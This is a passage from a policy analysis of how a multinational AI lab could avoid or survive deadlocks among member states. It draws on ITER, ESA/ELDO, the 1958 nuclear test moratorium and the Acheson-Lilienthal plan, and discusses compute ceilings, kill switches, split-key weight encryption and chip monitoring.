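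The threat works only if the others notice a violation soon enough. If safety again advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if firms detect violations quickly enough. When racing is very dangerous, firms can sustain restraint even if they detect hidden work late, though with any delay a race is also possible if each expects the other to race. When racing is not dangerous enough, even quick detection does not sustain restraint.

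Secrecy is most harmful in an exclusive lab, because a member that restarts its national program ends the lab's monopoly. If the remaining members can see that a departing member has no large data centre, they can wait to respond. If it could be training a model in secret, they have to decide whether to respond based on suspicion, and those with strong reserves may not want to give it a head start. A race is most likely when several members could reach the frontier and none can be sure what the others are doing.

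Whether deadlock slows frontier AI development also depends mainly on whether the lab is exclusive. Deadlock can delay development if an exclusive lab includes every leading developer and its members obey the ban on national programs, but it slows the members of a non-exclusive lab much less. A departure from a non-exclusive lab is also less alarming, because the partners already knew about the departing member's national program.

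EFAI is non-exclusive and far from the frontier, so if a member left, the others would probably worry more about the added cost than about a race. If its seven states split the public costs equally and one left, each remaining state's share would rise by about 17%. That might push out a state that already had doubts, but it would hardly start a race among the others.

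## Design choices that keep a disagreement from ending the project

An exit penalty can keep a member in a joint AI lab without settling the dispute that made it want to leave. Founders can also adopt rules that end disputes sooner, limit the harm from a deadlock, or give members less reason to fear one another. Governments have tried most of these measures when cooperating on reactors, rockets and bombs, with mixed results.

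### Paying the side that gives way

By late 2003 the six partners in the ITER fusion reactor had two possible sites left. The European Union, China and Russia wanted Cadarache in southern France, while Japan, South Korea and the United States wanted Rokkasho in northern Japan. Ministers met near Washington that December but did not choose a site. They could not decide by a vote, according to Times Higher Education's *Decision on ITER postponed until February at the earliest* (2004), and a vote would have been tied. Each side tried to win over a partner from the other, but a 4–2 majority was not desirable, according to ITER's own history of the dispute. The outvoted partners would still have had to help pay for the reactor.

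People were soon discussing what the loser might get. In February, Science (2004) described suggestions that Japan could host an accelerator for testing materials at Rokkasho and use its existing reactor at Naka as a companion to ITER. By the autumn there was an offer under which Europe would pay 58% of the cost of ITER, Japan 18% and the other four partners 10% each. These shares add up to 116%, and the surplus would go to fusion research in Japan, which would also get more than its share of the industrial contracts.

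Japan did not accept. *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (Physics Today, 2005) reports that Satoru Ohtake, one of Japan's negotiators, complained that Europe insisted on its own site and would not discuss separately what the host and the loser would each receive. On 26 November 2004, European ministers authorized the European Commission to start ITER with fewer partners if it could not reach a deal with Japan. Europe presented Japan with a plan for a "privileged partnership" the same day. In *Europe prepares to go for fusion alone* (Butler, 2004), Ohtake said that anyone who expected the authorization to put pressure on Japan was wrong. The threat was still fairly credible, because France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had volunteered to pay more.

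In May 2005 the two sides agreed on terms for a "host" and a "non-host" without formally deciding which side would host. The six partners then met in Moscow on 28 June and chose Cadarache as the site. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) sets out the terms.

| | Host (Europe) | Non-host (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of construction costs | 50% | 10% |
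| Share of orders for components | 40% | 20% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% |
| Payment for extra fusion research in Japan | €339 million | The same (¥49 billion) |

Europe also promised to back a Japanese candidate for director-general, hold many of the council's meetings in Japan, and accept a voting system it could not dominate.

The cost split was almost the same as the one Japan had turned down. The ¥49 billion payment was 8.6% of the ¥570 billion construction cost given in The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan, EU reach basic agreement over ITER* (2005). Adding it brings Europe's total to about 59% and Japan's to about 19%, compared with 58% and 18% in the autumn. The main change was that the negotiators agreed on terms for the losing bidder before choosing the winner, as Japan had wanted. This was partly a formality, since Japan was already preparing to give up its bid.

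Japan had other reasons to concede. Yasuo Shimomura, the leader of ITER's international team, said more delay would have harmed both ITER and fusion research, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). The effect of the compensation is hard to separate from the effects of the European threat and the prospect of harmful delay.

Compensation makes giving in more attractive, so a member has less reason to hold out or leave. If the winner in Fearon's example gave the loser a quarter of the difference between the two deals, the gap between winning and losing would halve, and the average delay would fall from a year to about six months.

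The founders of a joint AI lab could agree in advance on how to divide the costs and benefits of hosting a large data centre. The host country might pay more of the data centre's cost, while the other members got extra contracts, staff positions or computing time. Members would find this easier to accept before they knew where the data centre would be. Fixed terms would also prevent a member from demanding more the longer it held out.

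Compensation works badly when a member objects that a model is dangerous, because extra contracts might persuade the member's government to drop the objection without making the model safer.

The losing side also has to trust the promises made to it. Japan's Kaname Ikeda was the nominee for director-general within five months, according to CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team*, and Japan and Euratom put the extra research into a separate treaty. But Europe also promised to support Japan as the site of DEMO, a demonstration power plant meant to follow ITER, and that promise is worth little until the partners agree to build the plant. A promise about the model after an AI lab's next one could lose its value much sooner.

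### Letting members choose what they pay for

In the 1960s Western European governments ran two space organizations. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) built scientific satellites. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) built the Europa rocket, with a first stage from Britain, a second from France and a third from Germany.

By 1968 Britain wanted to stop paying for rockets. According to Krige and Russo's *A history of the European Space Agency* (2000), that December it used a clause on further programs to declare itself "not interested" in the latest plan for ELDO's Europa rocket. Italy, unhappy with its share of the work, did the same. The members then couldn't pass a budget for 1969, and ELDO operated on monthly instalments until April. Britain and Italy agreed to vote for the budget only after negotiating smaller contributions. Belgium, France, Germany and the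 Netherlands covered the Italian shortfall and promised to pay for any overruns.

Europa II had more serious problems than its budget. After it broke up in flight in November 1971, a commission found that nobody had overall technical authority and that the wiring in the third stage violated basic rules. France and Germany agreed to stop the program in April 1973, while the next rocket was on its way to the launch site in French Guiana.

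European governments replaced this single shared rocket with a package of projects, each led by a different country. France wanted a new launcher, which became Ariane. Germany wanted Spacelab, a laboratory to fly in the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite called Marots.

| Share of the cost, August 1973 | Launcher | Spacelab | Marots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 62.5% | 10% | 15% |
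| Germany | About 19% | 52.6% | 20% |
| Britain | About 2.5% | 6.3% | 56% |

No lead country could get its own project without helping with the others. The British minister Michael Heseltine told Parliament that all the parts had to be agreed "if the package as a whole was to stand" (Hansard, 1973). The Americans needed an answer on Spacelab by mid-August, and Italy couldn't yet commit. The Belgian chairman, Charles Hanin, asked each delegation in private for the most it could pay. The offers still fell short, so at five in the morning on 1 August the ministers assigned the rest to "Italy and others".

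The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ESRO and ELDO, made members' freedom to choose projects permanent. Its convention, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1983), requires every member to take part in certain mandatory activities. Members also take part in each optional program unless they formally declare themselves not interested. According to ESA, only the general and science budgets were mandatory at first, while six optional programs, including Ariane and Spacelab, had their own budgets.

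Under this arrangement, a dissatisfied member can drop one program and keep the rest. This makes staying more worthwhile, since the member no longer has to pay for work it dislikes. The arrangement also avoids many disputes, because the states that want a project can go ahead without persuading the others.

ELDO had also given its members a way out, but it had little to offer them besides the Europa rocket. When Britain lost interest in the rocket, the other members couldn't respond by building only part of it. ESA had enough projects for almost every government to find one it wanted.

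A single large training run is much more like ELDO's rocket. Suppose that five members each supply a fifth of the chips for a run that takes four months. If one opts out, the run takes five months, and if two do, it takes almost seven. The lab also has to decide who may use the finished model. If members that opted out can use it, the others will be tempted to opt out too. If only the members that contributed can use it, they have in effect formed a smaller lab. Opting out also wouldn't protect a state that thought the model was dangerous, because the other members could still train it.

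Optional programs suit the work around a model better than the model itself. A lab could require all its members to fund security, safety research and one core model, and let them choose whether to pay for versions for medicine, particular languages or government offices. A lab with many research projects, as EFAI may become, could make most of its work optional. But a member could then drop one program after another and spend the money at home. Because the rules would allow each withdrawal, its partners might not recognize a defection until it was nearly complete.

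### Keeping the rest of the lab running

ESRO did well while ELDO was stuck. In December 1968, the month ELDO failed to pass its budget, ESRO launched its third satellite in little more than six months. ESRO had its own budget and used American rockets, so it didn't have to wait for Europa.

The separation lasted less than two years. In November 1970 Belgium, France and Germany said they would block part of ESRO's budget until the other members clarified their position on a complete space program that included launchers. France then threatened to leave ESRO. The two organizations were legally separate, but the same governments paid for both and could use one to put pressure on the other.

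Separating the parts of FCAS mostly postponed the effects of the deadlock, because the parts depended on one another technically. The companies working on the engine, sensors and combat cloud at first needed only general information about the fighter, but Archambault explains that they needed much more detail to build demonstrators. The partners also disagreed about "Item Zero", the plan for fitting all the systems together.

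An AI lab could separate some of its work more cleanly. It can run existing models, pay its staff, guard its data centres and study safety without knowing how large the next training run will be. This work needs funding that continues when members can't agree on a new budget, as ELDO's monthly instalments did. The lab can also train its next model while members dispute the release of another. But it can't separate training from a dispute over safety thresholds, because it needs those thresholds to decide whether the next run may go ahead.

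Isolation reduces what members lose during a deadlock. Halving the monthly loss in the earlier example kept the member in the lab for 16 months instead of seven. But isolation also makes waiting easier for the member blocking the decision, so the deadlock may last longer. Isolation is most useful when waiting is likely to help resolve the disagreement, for instance because an election is due or researchers are about to finish a relevant safety test.

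### Allowing reserves but limiting them

A total ban on national AI programs would deter some states from joining and lead others to hide their work, so the founders could let each member keep a declared program below a compute ceiling. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, sets the ceiling at 10<sup>27</sup> operations per training run and lets the project change it as algorithms improve.

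A fixed ceiling becomes looser every year. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations next year could match one of 10<sup>27</sup> today. To keep national models at the same level, the ceiling would have to fall just as fast. Epoch AI's range is wide, however, and after one year the right replacement for a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> could be anywhere from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The lab could adjust the ceiling each year after testing the best models trained below it, but a deadlocked lab might fail to agree on a new figure. The treaty therefore needs a schedule that applies unless members vote to change it.

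The founders would also have to limit how many chips each member has, because a ceiling on training runs doesn't prevent a member from preparing to break it. A member with as many chips as a planned EU gigafactory could reach the ceiling in about four months, while one with a tenth as many would need more than three years. A limit on chips is harder to accept, however, because chips have so many other uses.

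Members could go further during a deadlock and agree to a standstill, a promise not to start or expand large national training runs until a certain date. This would mainly reduce their fear of one another. In the earlier example with four partners, a standstill would keep a member from racing if it made each partner seem 90% likely to hold back instead of 80%.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1958 they stopped testing bombs while they negotiated a ban. The American commitment expired at the end of 1959, but all three continued to refrain from testing as the talks dragged on. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more followed within about two months, including the largest ever detonated. The Soviet Union must have prepared many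 of these tests while still observing the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September.

The moratorium did prevent tests for almost three years, which would be a very long time in AI. Its weakness was that it covered explosions but not the preparations for them. A standstill on training would have the same weakness if members could keep buying chips and assembling teams so they could start as soon as it ended.

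A fixed end date makes a standstill easier to accept but weakens it near the end. Suppose a standstill lasts six months and partners need two months to detect a restart. If a member restarts in the fifth month, its partners will find out only after the standstill has ended, when restarting is legal. The last two months therefore offer little protection. The lab could reduce this problem by punishing an early restart even if members discover it after the standstill ends.

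If the end date only frees every member to train, members can predict when a race is likely to begin. A better design would have some decision take effect on that day. A joint AI lab could let a smaller majority decide, as Intelsat's 60-day rule did, or have an arbitrator choose between the members' final offers.

### Making a seizure pointless

Members may also fear that one of them will take over the lab. American advisers faced a similar problem in early 1946, when they wrote a plan for international control of atomic energy for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the five advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of the plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which put much more emphasis on punishment.

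The advisers doubted that inspectors could control nuclear plants owned by rival governments, so they wanted an international authority to run the plants. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, so the authority would spread them among many countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A state that seized its plants would gain no advantage, because other states would have similar ones. The seizure would also give those states an unmistakable warning and time to respond before the first state could build many bombs.

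The talks failed, so nobody tested the idea. It would have protected states only if the plants were spread fairly evenly and the other states could use theirs quickly. It also didn't address the knowledge and bombs the United States already had.

MacAskill's plan for AI has a similar but lopsided balance. If the eight other founders equally shared the half of the compute outside the United States, each would have about 6%. Canada would gain little by seizing its data centre, because the others would still have 94% of the compute. If the United States seized its half, the other half would be spread over eight countries, and the United States could add its own companies' chips. The balance therefore protects the project well against its small members but much less against the United States.

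This is why the plan adds kill switches, which would let the leaders of all nine founding countries shut down the data centres. MacAskill leaves open whether one leader could do so alone. If one could, each founder would have a veto over every training run, including those the American majority had approved. Accidents and misuse would also become more likely. If each founder had a 1% chance of wrongly using the switch in any given month, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 66%.

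Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce that risk, but it would also give a government that was seizing a data centre more time to disconnect the switch. A possible compromise is to let any founder stop a data centre for a few days, after which it restarts unless a majority objects.

The third protection is to encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that nobody can decrypt the weights unless six founders, or two thirds, agree. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. The key is hidden in a curve that any six points determine, and each founder receives one point. Five founders who combine their points learn nothing about the key.

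Splitting the key could change who has power in the project. If four small founders control four of the nine pieces, they can together refuse to unlock a model, so they regain the veto that the draft treaty's voting rules had taken from them. The United States, by contrast, can veto a model's release in a vote, but the other eight founders hold more than enough pieces to decrypt the weights without it.

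The founders could avoid some of these conflicts by dividing the key the way they divide the votes, for example by giving the United States more pieces and requiring some of its pieces for a major decision. They could also unlock the weights for an entire training run in advance, so that nobody could interrupt it halfway. But chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. MacAskill proposes the arrangement only if it is technically feasible.

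These protections make leaving less attractive, because a departing member cannot take a usable copy of the weights or most of the machines. They also make joining safer for small states. However, they allow more governments to stop the lab's work, which raises the risk of deadlock.

### Seeing a restart in time

Members can respond more calmly to a deadlock if they know whether anyone has restarted a national program. How soon they would find out depends mainly on whether that program needs a new data centre. The estimates below are rough.

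| How a member restarts | What its partners might notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a large new data centre | Construction, power lines and chip orders | Months before training begins |
| Switches a known data centre to training | Little from outside, but monitoring devices could detect it | Days with monitoring, perhaps never without it |
| Spreads the run over many small sites | Chip purchases, network links and staff movements | Months, or not at all |
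| Improves a copied model | Leaks from staff, or the finished model | Often only afterwards |

Large new data centres are hard to hide. In racks of 72, 100,000 of Nvidia's 2024 chips need almost 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is roughly what 400,000 German households use on average. Epoch AI tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits. But when it launched its public database in November 2025, the sites in it accounted for only about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

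An existing data centre is harder to check because it looks much the same from above whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check what thousands of advanced chips are doing. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with some combination of these, but much of the technology still had to be built or tested.

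Inspectors might not have to examine every chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later ask a developer to account for it. If a secret run used 10% of a country's registered chips, and inspectors could recognize the run from any one of those chips, a random check of 22 chips would have a 90% chance of finding it. If the run used only 1%, they would need to check about 230 for the same chance. Neither check would find a run on chips the country had never registered.

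That makes records of chip sales important. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes requiring states to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's level. These rules would leave far less room for a hidden program but would also subject many universities and small companies to inspection.

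Monitoring reduces the lead a member can gain in secret and gives the others time to respond, though it doesn't stop a member from leaving. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, discovering a secret run after two months instead of six would cut its owner's lead from three months to one. Partners that expect to discover a restart early have less reason to begin their own programs as a precaution.

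False alarms could have the opposite effect. Suppose one member in twenty is hiding a program, and inspections detect 95% of hidden programs but also lead to false accusations against 5% of honest members. Half of all accusations would then be false. A lab therefore needs a second check before anyone retaliates, preferably one that takes days rather than months.

### Which devices work together

Some of these devices conflict with each other. European governments reached their space agreement by linking three projects, whereas isolation keeps disputes separate. If a lab protected every budget from every dispute, its members would have little left to trade. It could instead guarantee salaries, security and safety research for a year or two and leave later spending open to bargaining.

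Dispersed data centres conflict with limits on national reserves, because a data centre that protects its host against an American takeover also gives the host a good start on a national program. They also give spies more places to attack. Kill switches and split keys can undo a rule for breaking deadlocks if the losing side can still use them to stop the machines. Monitoring reveals which member could leave most easily, which may help that member demand better terms.

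| Device | Exclusive lab | Non-exclusive lab |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the loser | Suits disputes over sites and contracts | Suits the same disputes |
| Optional programs | Suit applications, but not the largest run | Suit most of the work |
| Isolating a dispute | Useful if existing models stay in service | Useful and fairly easy |
| Declared reserves and a standstill | Very important | Would make the lab partly exclusive |
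| Protection against seizure | Important, but adds vetoes | Rarely worth the extra vetoes |
| Monitoring of chips | Needed for a standstill | Budget and staff figures may be enough |

The founders of an exclusive lab should set up monitoring before they rely on a standstill, because without it honest members would wait while others might be training. They also have to decide who can vote and who can stop the machines at the same time, or the two sets of rules may contradict each other, as they do in MacAskill's plan.

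EFAI needs far less protection. A standstill would require France to restrain Mistral because of a quarrel in a lab that doesn't compete with it. The seven founders would gain more from optional research programs, a core budget that carries over when they disagree, and an early agreement on what countries hosting the lab's facilities owe the others. They can still write these into the statutes before the lab starts work.
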